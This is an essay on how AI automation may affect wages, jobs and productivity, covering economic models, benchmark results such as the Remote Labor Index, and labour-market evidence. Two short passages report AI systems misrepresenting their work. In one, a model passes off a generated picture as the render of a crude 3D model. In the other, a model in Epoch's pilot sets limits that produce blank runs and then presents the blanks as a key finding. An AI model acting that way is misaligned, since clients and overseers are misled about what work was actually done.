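| 50% | 3.6 | 3.3 | 91% |
| 70% | 7.2 | 4.7 | 65% |
| 80% | 9.6 | 3.7 | 38% |
| 90% | 11.0 | 1.2 | 11% |
| 91% or more | 11.0 | 1.0 | 9% |

Automation raises wages at first because machinery is plentiful and labour is scarce. When machines do half of the tasks, each automated task gets 20 units of machinery, while each human task gets only 2 units of labour. The machines' output is worth little without the human tasks, so workers can earn high wages.

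But displaced workers crowd into the remaining tasks. When machines do 90 per cent of the tasks, each human task has 10 units of labour and each automated one has 11 units of machinery, so labour is hardly scarcer than machinery. Just past that point, a unit of each earns the same. The economy then produces eleven times as much as it did without machines, but the wage is back where it began. If tasks are stronger complements, the fall comes later and is steeper. With an elasticity of 0.2, wages climb until machines do about 80 per cent of tasks and soon afterwards drop by about 85 per cent.

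The table holds the amount of machinery fixed. In practice automation makes machinery more profitable, investors build more of it, and labour becomes scarcer again. Wages therefore depend on how fast investment grows relative to automation. With the long tail and the parameter values that Korinek and Suh chose, wages grow for ever as long as machines take over less than about 18 per cent of the remaining tasks each year, and they grow fastest at about 9 per cent. At 1 per cent a year, output and wages grow by about 2 per cent, much as they have in rich countries over the past century.

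Korinek and Suh also simulate full automation after 20 years and after five. In both cases wages collapse before machines can do every task, and in the five-year case this happens after about three years. Their parameter values imply that wages end up at a little over a third of their starting level, in an economy growing by 18 per cent a year. In another simulation, AI automates many tasks in a burst but leaves a long tail of harder ones. Wages collapse there as well, then start to recover after about nine years, once investment has caught up.

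These numbers illustrate the model and aren't forecasts, since nobody knows how real tasks are spread along the line. Later models support parts of the story. In *Data-Driven Automation*, Farboodi, Koh and Xia (2026) assume that automation needs data. They find that even when the economy is heading for full automation, people's share of tasks shrinks slowly in the long run, yet growth is explosive and long-run wages stagnate. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) emphasises that AI also makes people more productive in the tasks they keep. Near full automation, labour income depends on how this gain compares with the fall in the number of those tasks, and on how productive the rest of the economy becomes.

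### When compute sets the wage

Korinek and Suh treat every task as something the economy needs. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, drops this assumption and divides work into two kinds, bottleneck and supplementary. Output can't grow without limit unless the amount or price of bottleneck work does too. His examples include producing food and energy, moving goods, keeping order and doing science. The economy can grow without more supplementary work, and without that work becoming extremely expensive. He suggests hospitality, literature and customer support as examples, and admits that academic economics may belong on the list.

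Restrepo then assumes that AGI can do any work with some finite amount of compute, and that the world's compute grows without limit. Under these assumptions, machines eventually do every kind of bottleneck work, though people may do some of it alongside them. If only people could produce energy, for example, the supply would stay fixed while everything else grew. Energy would become more valuable until it was worth using compute to produce it. Supplementary work doesn't become more valuable in this way, so people may always do some of it.

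Once machines do all the bottleneck work, labour and compute simply add up. Suppose that a machine needs 2 units of compute to do what an engineer does in an hour. If she works for an hour, she frees those 2 units for use elsewhere, so her hour is worth exactly as much as 2 more units of compute. In the simplest case, with one kind of worker and no supplementary work, this gives:

output = A × (Q + C × H)

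Here Q is the economy's compute, H is the hours people work, C is the compute needed to replace one of those hours, and A is the output from one unit of compute. Before AGI, more machines usually made workers more productive, but after it they only add to output.

Her wage is A × C, the value of the compute she saves. If she can do several tasks, C refers to the task that would take a machine the most compute, because that is where she is most useful. People who do supplementary work earn less than this limit. If they earned more than the limit, firms would save money by automating the work.

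Labour's share of income then falls towards zero as compute grows, even though nobody's wage falls. Let A be 1, C be 2 and H be 100:

| Compute | Output | Total wages | Labour's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1,200 | 200 | 17% |
| 10,000 | 10,200 | 200 | 2% |
| 100,000 | 100,200 | 200 | 0.2% |

Ending the need for human work could take a long time, even after AGI arrives. Restrepo puts the capacity of all the world's computers at about 10^21 operations a second and that of one human brain at between 10^16 and 10^18, so eight billion brains have at least 80,000 times the capacity of all computers. If replacing a worker took as much compute as the worker's brain has, the world's compute would have to double at least 16 times to match humanity's. Machines may need far less, since few jobs use the whole brain, but the claim that labour's share of income will vanish still applies to the distant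 future, not to the day AGI arrives.

Computing power may also grow more slowly. Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, point out that yearly gains in microprocessor performance fell from 52 per cent around the turn of the century to 4 per cent in 2015–2018. Better algorithms have more than made up for this in AI so far, but Thompson and colleagues expect algorithmic gains to reach limits as well. AI could therefore be capable of doing a job for decades before it is cheap enough to use.

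In Restrepo's account, the path of wages during the transition depends on whether chips or discoveries are in short supply. If AI can do the work but chips are scarce, firms automate gradually and total wages rise throughout. If chips are plentiful but each new ability requires a discovery, wages move in sudden jumps. Suppose AI does nineteen of the twenty tasks in an audit, and only people can question the finance director. The few who do this well may earn a great deal until AI can do it too, when their pay drops at once to the cost of the compute that would replace them. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) calls this kind of wage premium "precarious". It argues that pay will hold up longest for work whose results are hard to measure, and that any breakthrough in measuring them could end the premium.

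### What Restrepo's guarantee covers

Restrepo also proves that total wages can't end up below their pre-AGI level. He imagines a small group of workers who move to a zone without AGI and produce things the old way, earning at least the old wages. If the AGI economy paid less than that, moving them would raise total output. But a competitive economy already maximizes output, so wages outside the zone must be at least as high as the old ones.

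Restrepo's guarantee is less reassuring than it sounds because his "pre-AGI" baseline is an economy with no compute at all, whereas today's workers already benefit from a good deal of automation. In the first table, wages begin at 1.0 without machines, peak at 4.7 and return to 1.0. The guarantee would rule out anything below 1.0, but people working at the peak would still lose nearly four fifths of their pay. Thompson and colleagues make the same criticism, saying it is unclear whether workers would gain from moving from today's partial automation to full automation.

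Technical progress could reduce the harm to workers. In Restrepo's model, if AGI also does science, better technology raises both output and wages, although labour's share of income still falls to zero. Korinek and Suh get a similar result when they automate research in their model, with wages rising again after they collapse. In both models, workers' best hope is that AI makes the economy so productive that even a tiny share of its income is a good income.

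### Reports and care visits

Optimists often reply that people will always have work because of comparative advantage. Someone has a comparative advantage in a task if they give up less other output by doing it than others would, even if others do it better. The argument is correct but limited. Suppose that machines can do two tasks, writing reports and making care visits to elderly people, far better than people can.

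| | Reports in an hour | Visits in an hour | Reports given up for each visit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine | 100 | 10 | 10 |
| Person | 1 | 0.5 | 2 |

Human work can still add to output when machines are better at every task. Suppose a town needs 10 visits and as many reports as possible, and has 10 machine-hours and 20 human hours available. A machine can write 100 reports or make 10 visits in an hour, while a person takes one hour to write a report and two to make a visit. If the machines make the visits, they spend one hour on them and write 900 reports in the other nine, while the people write 20, for a total of 920. If the people make the visits, the machines can write 1,000 reports. The town gets 80 more reports this way because a machine could write ten reports in the time it takes to make a visit, while a person could write only two.

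But the same numbers limit what the town will pay a person. In an hour she makes half a visit, which a machine could make in 0.05 hours. If renting a machine costs $20 an hour, the machine does her hour's work for $1, so nobody will pay her more than $1 an hour.

She earns the full dollar if the town wants more visits than people can make, because machines then have to make the rest and the cost of using them sets the price. If people could make more visits than the town wants, they would compete for the work and push the wage down. It could fall no lower than 0.01 machine-hours, or 20 cents, since she could always write a report instead.

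Some people object that, under the trade theory that goes back to the economist David Ricardo, machines and people should specialise completely, so machines should leave the visits to people. Restrepo replies that the theory implies only that at least one side specialises. When one side is far larger, it makes both goods and its costs determine their prices, as the machines do in a town that wants many visits.

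How bad a wage of $1 an hour is for a worker depends on prices. If machines make reports for 20 cents and visits for $2, an hour's pay buys five reports or half a visit. Working alone without machines, she could have produced one report or half a visit in that hour, so she can get at least as much of either as before. This illustrates Restrepo's guarantee. But she also needs food and housing, and nothing in the example makes those cheaper.

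Comparative advantage shows that there is something useful for a person to do, but not that there will be as many jobs as people who want them, or that the jobs will pay enough to live on. The essay *On comparative advantage and AGI* makes this point by comparing people with horses, which are still kept, mostly for entertainment, but in far smaller numbers than before the car.

### Land, energy and other things machines can't make

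Barnett (2025) argues in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* that the limited supply of land and energy, which food and housing require, could eventually make human labour worthless. He accepts that technology may raise productivity fast enough in the short run to keep wages stable or even increase them. Once technical progress slows, though, land and energy will probably limit the economy, because investment can't expand them. As more AI workers share the same land, each additional worker, human or machine, adds less to output, so human wages could fall below what a person needs to survive.

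*Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (Korinek, 2024) describes how, for most of history, land was scarce and population grew until an extra worker produced barely enough to survive. Industry made labour the scarce resource, and average pay rose about twentyfold. Korinek sees no reason for labour to keep this position once machines can replace it. Machines could multiply much faster than people ever did, and because they don't need food, their numbers wouldn't stop growing at the point where people went hungry.

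The objection also weakens the optimistic case in the Korinek and Suh model. In their most favourable simulation, automation is slow and some tasks always remain for people. They then add a fixed resource, such as minerals, that receives 10 per cent of income. With this change, wages peak after about ten years, and after about 25 years labour is no scarcer than machinery. Having tasks that always remain for people is therefore not enough to protect wages if something else limits the building of machines.

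Restrepo replies that AGI would help expand the supply of land and energy, for instance through better ways of generating power. Even if it didn't, he argues, wages plus the income from land and other scarce resources would still be higher than before. In his words, "we own these other factors just as we own labor".

His second reply is right about society as a whole, but not about everyone in it. A care worker who owns her house and some farmland would gain as land became more valuable, but one who rents would see her rent rise while her wage fell. The zone without AGI wouldn't save her either, because it would have to outbid the AI economy for land. Scarce resources are therefore a strong reason to doubt that wages alone would support everyone. It is much less clear how soon scarcity would have this effect, because better technology can get much more out of the same land and energy.

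### Jobs made of linked tasks

Another argument that people would still be needed is based on how the tasks in a job depend on each other. In *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, Alex Imas gives the examples of a restaurant, which can't use a cook who follows only most of the recipe, and a band, which can't use a drummer who is only mostly on the beat. In such jobs, one bad step spoils the others. Economists call this O-ring production, after the seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger.

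Gans and Goldfarb's *O-Ring Automation* (2026) models a worker who divides her time among tasks, where the quality of the whole job is the product of the quality of each task. Suppose an audit consists of reading the accounts and questioning the director, and the quality of each is the share of the day the auditor spends on it. If she splits the day evenly, the audit's quality is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. If AI does the reading with a quality of 0.3, she can spend the whole day on questions, and the audit's quality rises to 1 × 0.3 = 0.3, even though the AI reads worse than she did. If the AI's quality improves to 0.9, so does the audit's, and her questioning is worth three times as much as before. Workers' income can therefore rise while machines take over part of their job.

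The argument holds as long as there is something AI can't do well, and AGI removes that condition. If AI could do both tasks with a quality of 0.9, it would produce an audit of 0.81 without her, and adding her would raise this only to 0.9. She would still be useful, but only because her questioning was better than the AI's, and her value would disappear if the AI caught up.

People can also lose work that they do better than AI when tasks are linked. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* attributes this to the time it takes to check AI's output. Suppose an auditor can match payments to invoices in 30 minutes and write a summary in three hours. AI can do either task, but it gets each right only 90 per cent of the time. She needs 45 minutes to check each attempt, and AI has to try again after a failure. Handing over the matching alone would take her 50 minutes on average, so she should do it herself.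 Handing over the summary would take her 50 minutes on average instead of three hours.

That suggests she should do the matching and the AI should write, which takes her 80 minutes. But if the AI does both and she checks only the finished summary, she needs about 56 minutes, though the chance that everything is right falls to 81 per cent. The AI takes over the matching, even though she was better placed to do it, because doing it herself would have interrupted the AI's sequence of steps.

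The paper found signs of this in real work. AI is more likely to perform the same kind of step in workflows where it also performs the neighbouring steps. Some of the evidence relies on a language model's guess at the order of tasks, but the results also held for business processes whose steps practitioners had put in order. Linked tasks therefore protect jobs while AI is weak at some step, but can speed up job losses once AI is reliable enough to run the whole chain.

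### Work that people want other people to do

The economist Daniel Susskind asks what work would be left for people if machines outdid them at every economically useful task, and he names three limits to automation. The general equilibrium limit is comparative advantage, which means people may still do the tasks at which they are least outmatched. The preference limit is that customers may prefer goods and services that a person provides. The moral limit is that people may believe a human should do certain tasks, such as sentencing a criminal.

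His best example of the preference limit is chess. After losing to Deep Blue, Garry Kasparov wondered whether professional tournaments would continue and still find sponsors. He put his hopes in teams of a person and a computer, which for a time could beat a computer alone. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaZero, after about a day of playing against itself, won a hundred-game match against the best existing chess program without losing a game. It is no longer clear that a human partner adds anything to such a program.

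Ordinary chess was nevertheless more popular by late 2022 than at any time since the 1972 world championship match. Spectators cared who was playing as well as how good the moves were. Susskind thinks people also value human achievement in sport and human feeling in art. In some kinds of care, they may want somebody to share their suffering, which a machine can't do unless it has feelings of its own. Thompson and colleagues agree about sport, and can't see how any amount of compute would replace the athletes.

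Chess is still popular although computers play it better than people, but this is weak evidence that human jobs would survive AGI, because most players are unpaid and only a few can live on their winnings. Similarly, where cars replaced horses, people still keep some horses, but mainly for recreation. Concerts, matches and hand-made furniture would provide some human jobs, but customers have limited time to watch and listen.

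Susskind questions how long each limit will last. Comparative advantage does not guarantee enough work or a decent wage, and in some of his models people crowd into a shrinking set of tasks until their wages fall to zero. Preferences for human work can also change. Few patients would insist on a human doctor if a machine were far better, and listeners might come to admire music because an AI made it. Restrepo similarly asks whether parents would keep a sick child from the best medical help because it lacked "the human touch".

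The moral limit could last the longest, but only among people whose reasons don't depend on results. People who want human judges because humans explain their decisions better should change their minds once machines give better explanations, but those who think only a human has the right to pass sentence would have no such reason to. Susskind expects even these people to waver as the machines' results keep improving.

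Keeping work for people also reduces output, and the loss grows as machines improve. Korinek and Susskind both expect some jobs to stay human by choice, and in the Korinek and Suh model enough such jobs would keep wages growing even when machines could do everything. Korinek and Suh simulate a government that slows automation to raise wages as fast as possible. The economy loses very little output at first, but eventually it loses almost everything it could have produced. A country would lose little by keeping its judges human, because it has few of them. Reserving enough work to support most adults would sacrifice much more output, and voters would have to choose to do so again each time the machines improved.

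## Whether the transition shows in work and the economy

The models of wages after AGI describe a world that may be decades away. A post-automation transition would start earlier and should show up in ordinary statistics. Workers' share of national income should fall as more of it goes to the owners of machines. Hours worked should also fall, output per hour should grow faster, and AI should be doing whole jobs from start to finish.

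These changes wouldn't all come at once. In Korinek and Suh's example, workers still receive 91 per cent of income when machines do half of all tasks, so the labour share falls late. Hours might rise at first. Cowen says AI has made him busier, because the reward for working harder now is unusually high and anyone who puts off learning to use AI falls behind. He expects more leisure in the end, but much of it would come in long retirements after years of intense work, so it wouldn't show up in statistics on the working week.

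Productivity is a better early measure, but a transition that has just begun is hard to see even there. Suppose firms give AI tasks that take up 1 per cent of all working hours, and checking the results uses up three tenths of the time saved. The same output then needs 0.7 per cent fewer hours. If this takes two years, it adds about a third of a percentage point a year to productivity growth. Growth in the United States has averaged about 2 per cent a year since the Second World War and often varies by more than a third of a point for temporary reasons. If the tasks took up 10 per cent of hours and firms handed them over within five years, growth would rise by about one and a half points a year, which would be easy to see.

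American productivity data are noisy. In the third quarter of 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, output per hour outside farming grew at an annual rate of 4.9 per cent from the previous quarter, but was only 1.9 per cent higher than a year before. Labour's share of output was 53.8 per cent, the lowest since the series began in 1947, but it had been falling since about 2000, long before chatbots, so AI can't be the main cause. The average working week in private firms was still about 34 hours. In October 2026 Todd still saw no large effect of AI on GDP or employment.

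### The Remote Labor Index

Whether AI can do whole jobs is a separate question, and the measured results have changed very quickly. The best-known measure is the Remote Labor Index, which the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI published in October 2025. Most of its 240 projects come from experienced freelancers on the platform Upwork, who sold the researchers samples of their past work. Each project consists of a brief, the files needed to carry it out, and the finished product, such as a floor plan, an animated advertisement or a data analysis.

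In *Remote Labor Index*, an AI gets the brief and files for a freelance project. Three evaluators then compare its work with the freelancer's and judge whether a reasonable client would accept it. The automation rate is the share of projects on which most evaluators accept the AI's work. The freelancers took a median of 11.5 hours per project and charged a median of $200, though a few projects cost more than $10,000.

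When Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* came out, the best AI agent, Manus, completed 2.5 per cent of the projects, or six. Nearly half of the failures were amateurish and more than a third were incomplete. In some architectural projects, the design of a house changed from one view to the next. The few successes were mostly in sound editing, logos and advertising images, report writing and data retrieval.

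| System | Published | Automation rate | Projects accepted, out of 240 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manus | October 2025 | 2.5% | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | July 2026 | 8.3% | 20 |
| Claude Fable 5 | July 2026 | 15.8% | 38 |
| GPT-6 Astra | November 2026 | 20.8% | 50 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | November 2026 | 21.3% | 51 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 41.3% | 99 |

Hinchcliffe (2026) reports in *The Looming Labor Cliff* that the November figures come from comparisons Anthropic published when it released Fable 5.2. The best score had risen more than sixteenfold in about a year, doubling roughly every three months. That rate can't continue, because one more doubling would bring the score to 83 per cent and the next would take it past 100.

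Some of the rise comes from better test conditions rather than from the models themselves. The first AI systems could spend at most $30 on a project. By July, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, the limit was $50, or $150 for Fable 5. The models also had up to 24 hours, more than thirty professional applications, and a second AI agent that acted as a demanding client and sent the work back until it passed or the budget ran out. These changes are fair, since firms would use AI in much the same way. A run that used the full $150 would be only slightly cheaper than the median freelancer.

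Buyers would also have to check what they got. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge to replace its human evaluators and tuned it to agree with them on older models. The judge then gave GPT-5.5 a score of 17.9 per cent, nearly three times the 6.3 per cent from the human evaluators. In one project, GPT-5.5 had to model a redesigned bathroom in 3D and produce a realistic picture of it. It made the picture with an image generator, and its 3D model was crude. Only someone who opened the 3D file would have noticed, so a client who can't use the software might pay without knowing.

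Unlike on METR's software tasks, AI's success rate on the Remote Labor Index doesn't fall as projects get longer. Current models finish in minutes some coding and digital art projects that would take a person hours, but they fail at transcribing music, which a skilled person does quickly. A firm therefore can't use a time horizon to predict which freelance work AI is about to take over.

### What 41 per cent leaves out

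Hinchcliffe warns that a score of 41.3 per cent doesn't mean AI will remove 41.3 per cent of jobs. The projects cover 23 of Upwork's 64 categories of work. The researchers left out anything that requires talking to the client, such as tutoring and customer service, and anything whose results take months to appear. Brand and Burnham (2026) add in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that the projects are well defined and mostly self-contained, so even a very high score wouldn't mean AI could replace a whole profession.

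Epoch AI tested something closer to a job by giving AI models its own staff's work, such as designing graphics and planning research, and marking the results as it would an employee's. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) found that the best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 per cent of the requirements on average, but a manager would have rejected or revised their work on every task. In a pilot experiment, Astra set the tested models' output limit so low that 22 per cent of runs returned no answer, then presented those blanks as a key finding about the models. About a month later, Epoch tested six models, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none met the employee standard.

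Fable 5.2 can thus satisfy clients on two freelance projects in five and still fall short as a member of staff, probably because a freelance brief already contains what the worker needs to know. At Epoch, the AI had to gather the context itself and learn the house style from examples. When Fable 5.1 tried this, it produced a cluttered chart, while the human designer's was simple. Fable 5.2's progress was also uneven. Zvi, in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, calls its gain on the Remote Labor Index large and important, but lists much smaller gains elsewhere, such as a rise from 6.4 to 7.2 per cent on a test of legal work.

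Running a business is even harder for AI. *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site Huxiu, describes a small shop in San Francisco that an AI managed on its own. The AI fell behind on the rent, carelessly approved staff leave, and lost $62,000 in the first four months.

### Jobs and layoffs

The American labour market was weak in late 2026 but not in crisis. HRD America's *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs* (2026) puts unemployment at 4.0 per cent, low by the standards of the past fifty years, although hiring had stalled.

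Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026) reports that the bank Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026. That is about 5,000 a month, compared with roughly 1.7 million layoffs and dismissals nationwide in an ordinary month. The pace may have picked up. The Center for AI Safety's *The AI Wage Loss Dashboard Is Live* cites a count by the consultancy Challenger, Gray & Christmas of more than 100,000 such cuts in the first half of 2026. If the two counts are comparable, about half of the layoffs in the three and a half years came in those six months.

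Both counts rely on what companies say, which can mislead in either direction. A firm with falling sales may prefer to tell investors that AI made its staff unnecessary. Another may let AI take over a department's work and not replace the people who leave, so it never announces layoffs. November's stalled hiring would fit the second case, but it would equally fit employers who were nervous about the economy.

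Goldman thinks AI is holding down employment in marketing, graphic design, customer service and parts of the technology industry. It also estimates that construction employment tied to data centres is 319,000 jobs above trend. On these figures, building AI has so far created more jobs than companies admit to cutting because of it. However, few laid-off designers will retrain as electricians, and the construction jobs will last only as long as the building does.

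An effect should appear first in freelancing, because clients can stop hiring freelancers without dismissing anyone. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with Upwork, found that demand was shifting and that AI-related projects had larger budgets and involved more hours. Both companies benefit from the idea that AI creates work. Clients with AI-related projects may also be bigger firms, so the finding doesn't show whether an illustrator, for example, will have more or less work.

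### Young workers in exposed occupations

The strongest evidence that AI is already replacing people concerns workers at the start of their careers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen of Stanford University used monthly records from ADP, the largest American payroll company, covering millions of workers. They ranked occupations by exposure to AI, meaning how many of their tasks it can do, with software development and customer service near the top. They then compared employment in more and less exposed occupations within each age group after ChatGPT came out in late 2022.

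By the summer of 2025, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13 per cent relative to other occupations. Older workers in the same occupations kept their jobs, and pay hardly changed. The losses were concentrated where people mostly use AI to do tasks for them, and were largely absent where they use it to help with tasks. Huxiu reported in September 2026 that employment in this age group was 19 per cent below the expected level in highly exposed occupations, though its baseline may differ.

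A rival explanation is that technology firms hired too many people when borrowing was cheap in 2021, then stopped taking on beginners when interest rates rose in 2022. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tried to rule this out by comparing young workers within the same firm in the same month, so that a firm cutting back everywhere wouldn't affect the result. They also found a similar pattern after leaving out technology firms. But a firm that cut back mainly on junior programmers, for reasons unrelated to AI, would still look like a firm replacing them with AI. An American tax change in 2022 gave firms one such reason by stopping them from deducting the full cost of software development in the year they paid for it.

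The chatbots of 2023 couldn't do a junior programmer's job, so a decline that began then probably had another cause at first. AI is a more plausible cause of the later part, after agents could write and test whole programs.

In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Humlum and Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 workers in eleven exposed occupations in Denmark and linked their answers to official registers, which record what nearly everyone in the country earns. They found no significant effect of chatbots on earnings or hours in any of the occupations, and could rule out average effects larger than 1 per cent. Users saved about 3 per cent of their working time. The study is careful, but it covers the period up to 2024, before agents could finish long tasks, and a country where dismissing staff is fairly easy and unions are strong.

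A more recent survey by the European Central Bank, which Huxiu also reports, found that firms making heavy use of AI were more likely than others to add staff. AI may make these firms more productive and win them customers, as when the audit firm took on four times as many clients, or growing firms may have the money to buy AI. A survey can't distinguish between these explanations. Its result is also compatible with the Stanford finding, since a firm can add experienced people while hiring fewer beginners.

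### "AI as Normal Technology"

Most of the statistics show little disruption, as Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor would expect. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that AI will transform the economy over decades, as electricity did, and that people should stop treating it as a new species about to overtake them.

They base their main argument on a distinction between three processes that people tend to confuse. In invention, researchers develop better methods and train more capable models. In application, developers turn these into products reliable enough for a particular use. In diffusion, firms and public bodies adopt the products and reorganise around them. Invention can move as fast as laboratories work. Application is slower because developers often discover where a product fails only when people use it. Diffusion is slowest because it depends on how fast people change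 their habits, contracts and laws. AI affects the economy mainly through diffusion, so output doesn't jump when models suddenly become more capable.

Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of a tool that the medical software company Epic sold for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of the cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. Such failures give hospitals good reason to adopt new tools slowly, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect the longest delays in adoption wherever mistakes are dangerous.

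Electricity is the standard comparison for this kind of delay, and Cowen's estimate that the United States took roughly 40 years to distribute it well matches the history of factories. Public power stations opened in the early 1880s, yet the economic historian Paul David, in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), found that electric motors did not supply half of the power in American factories until around 1920. At first, owners replaced the steam engine with one big electric motor and left everything else in place, including the shafts and belts that carried power to every floor. This saved some coal, but the large gains came when each machine had its own motor, because owners could then build single-storey factories and arrange the machines in the order of the work. The change took time because someone had to work out the new design and owners had to wait until their old buildings wore out.

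An audit firm that uses AI to read contracts but still bills by the hour and trains its junior auditors on contracts resembles a factory that replaced its steam engine with an electric motor and changed little else. Bigger gains would require new ways of charging clients and training auditors, and perhaps new auditing rules.

Narayanan kept to this view in 2026. That year's events support him on the economy, since unemployment is 4.0 per cent even though AI can do two fifths of a set of real freelance projects. But the Remote Labor Index rose sixteenfold in a year, which weakens any reassurance readers took from the essay that products would be slow to follow models.

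### The case that AI is spreading faster

AI reaches people through the computers and phones they already have, so customers don't need new wires or buildings to use it. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) estimates that close to 53 per cent of the population were using generative AI, which produces text, images and code, within three years of its mass-market launch. The personal computer and the internet both spread more slowly.

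Narayanan and Kapoor had answered an earlier version of this point by arguing that counting users exaggerates how far a technology has spread. They noted that in August 2024 about 40 per cent of American adults had used generative AI, but for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of all working hours. They added that trying a free website is a much smaller step than buying a personal computer was in 1984.

Revenue is harder to dismiss, because firms pay according to how much they use. By Todd's count, the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic reached $100 billion by July 2026; superforecasters had expected $90 billion by the end of the year. AI can spread this fast and still be too small to show in national output. If every dollar of that revenue were worth three to the customer, and all the customers were American, the total would be about 1 per cent of the country's annual output. Stanford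 HAI estimates that American consumers get $172 billion a year in value from generative AI beyond what they pay for it. That is roughly half a per cent of output, and GDP leaves most of it out.

The data also lag behind model releases. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 on 9 November. The official American survey of employers for that month covers the pay period that includes the 12th, so firms had had only three days to make use of a model that completes 41 per cent of the projects.

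Hong and colleagues give another reason to expect automation to start late and then spread quickly. An employer gains little from AI that meets 65 per cent of the standard, because somebody still has to find and fix the mistakes. Once AI meets the whole standard, the employer hands over the task. This has already happened at Epoch with basic charts, which Fable 5.1 usually gets right first time. The economist Philip Trammell reaches a similar conclusion in a paper, which the *New AI Economics Brief* summarises by saying that automation may come later than people expect but happen faster.

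The rush would be more sudden if many tasks crossed the threshold together. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) studied more than 6,000 text-based work tasks, using over 60,000 evaluations by experienced workers. They found that AI mostly improved steadily across a broad range of tasks, with little sign of sudden jumps on narrow sets of them. If AI now performs much better on some tasks than on others, steady improvement would take tasks over the threshold one after another, and the economy would change gradually. But a great many tasks could cross within a year or two if AI is now at about the same level on most of them.

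### Figures that would tell the two views apart

In December 2026 it is reasonable to argue that the data lag, but people could make the same argument every year, since there will always be a new model that the statistics haven't caught up with. The argument therefore needs a date by which the effects should appear. Scores on the Remote Labor Index won't settle the matter, because Narayanan and Kapoor also expect AI's abilities to improve. The useful figures are those that depend on diffusion. The thresholds below are matters of judgement.

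| Figure | If AI spreads fast | If AI is a normal technology | Readable by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending on human freelancers in the work AI does best | Falls by half or more | Falls slowly or shifts to larger projects | End of 2027 |
| Employment gap for young workers in exposed occupations | Widens and reaches workers over 30 | Stays confined to beginners or closes | End of 2028 |
| American productivity growth, averaged over three years | Above 3 per cent | Between 1.5 and 2.5 per cent | 2030 |
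| Labour's share of output | Drops several points below its old trend | Continues its slow decline | Early 2030s |

Freelancing comes first because it faces the fewest of the obstacles that Narayanan and Kapoor describe. A client can buy a logo made by AI without reorganizing an institution. If AI could do most freelance projects by the end of 2027 and clients were still paying people as much for them as in 2025, that would be strong evidence that diffusion is slow even where there are few obstacles. A collapse in that spending would be weaker evidence about hospitals or audit firms, which face more obstacles.

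Productivity is the most important of the four. Three years of growth above about 3 per cent would be faster than the average during the computer boom of 1995 to 2004, the last time a new technology is generally agreed to have had a large effect. The growth would have to appear in industries that use AI, because building data centres raises output even if nobody does useful work with them. Some forecasts expect AI to take over AI research in 2027 or 2028, which would give firms about two years with very capable systems by 2030. If growth were still near 2 per cent then, a fast transition would look unlikely, though a slower one would remain possible.

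A recession before then would make AI's effect harder to identify, since it would raise unemployment and affect the youngest workers first, much as AI might. The recovery would help distinguish the two, because firms start hiring beginners again after an ordinary recession. If output recovered but the hiring of beginners didn't, AI would be a much more likely explanation.

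## Critics of the automation story itself

Both sides of the argument about diffusion agree that automation is the thing to watch and differ only about its speed. Some critics question that shared focus, objecting that the phrase "the coming automated world" presents choices as a forecast or leaves out much of the work people do. Most of them don't claim that AI is weak or will spread slowly.

### Future essentialism

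The Danish researcher Kasper Schiølin studied how the World Economic Forum promoted the "Fourth Industrial Revolution", its name for the present wave of robots, AI and connected machines. He called its approach "future essentialism", which means describing one future as fixed. In the Forum's account, that future is good for countries that prepare in time and dangerous for those that don't, so governments can only decide how to adapt. Smith and Fressoli make the same charge, pointing out that officials who plan for an automated economy are trying to keep up with policies that others adopted to promote automation.

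Some writers on the left support "fully automated luxury communism", the title of a 2019 book by Aaron Bastani. They want a socialist state to speed up automation and share out the resulting abundance. Smith and Fressoli object that these writers ask who should own the machines but never question automation itself. A new government might inherit systems that companies had designed to control workers, and have no plan for redesigning them. The charge is only partly fair. Manche and Carbonell (2022), in *Repoliticising the future of work*, note that Bastani says his vision isn't inevitable, although he presents human history as a series of technological disruptions leading towards it.

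Smith and Fressoli use "post-automation" to mean the skills and resources that let people use technology associated with automation for their own purposes. At Restart Parties, for example, volunteers teach people to mend broken devices. Other groups measure local pollution with cheap sensors, or build wireless networks where no company offers a connection. This meaning has little in common with how the term is used in discussions of AGI.

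| | Smith and Fressoli's meaning | The AGI meaning |
|---|---|---|
| What "post" refers to | Giving up automation as the goal of technology | Machines becoming the default way to do cognitive work |
| Who brings it about | Hackers, repair groups, co-operatives and social movements | AI companies and their customers |
| What changes | Who controls technology, and what for | Who does the thinking |
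| Effect on people's skills | People gain them by using and altering tools | People may lose them by delegating |
| Need for AGI | None | The world must be approaching it |
| Where it exists now | Small networks at the margins of industry | Lines of work in which AI does most of the tasks |

One workplace could fit both meanings if, for example, the five auditors formed a co-operative, ran an AI system they could inspect and alter, and decided together to give it eighteen of the twenty tasks in an audit. If a manager made them hand over the same eighteen tasks, only the AGI meaning would apply.

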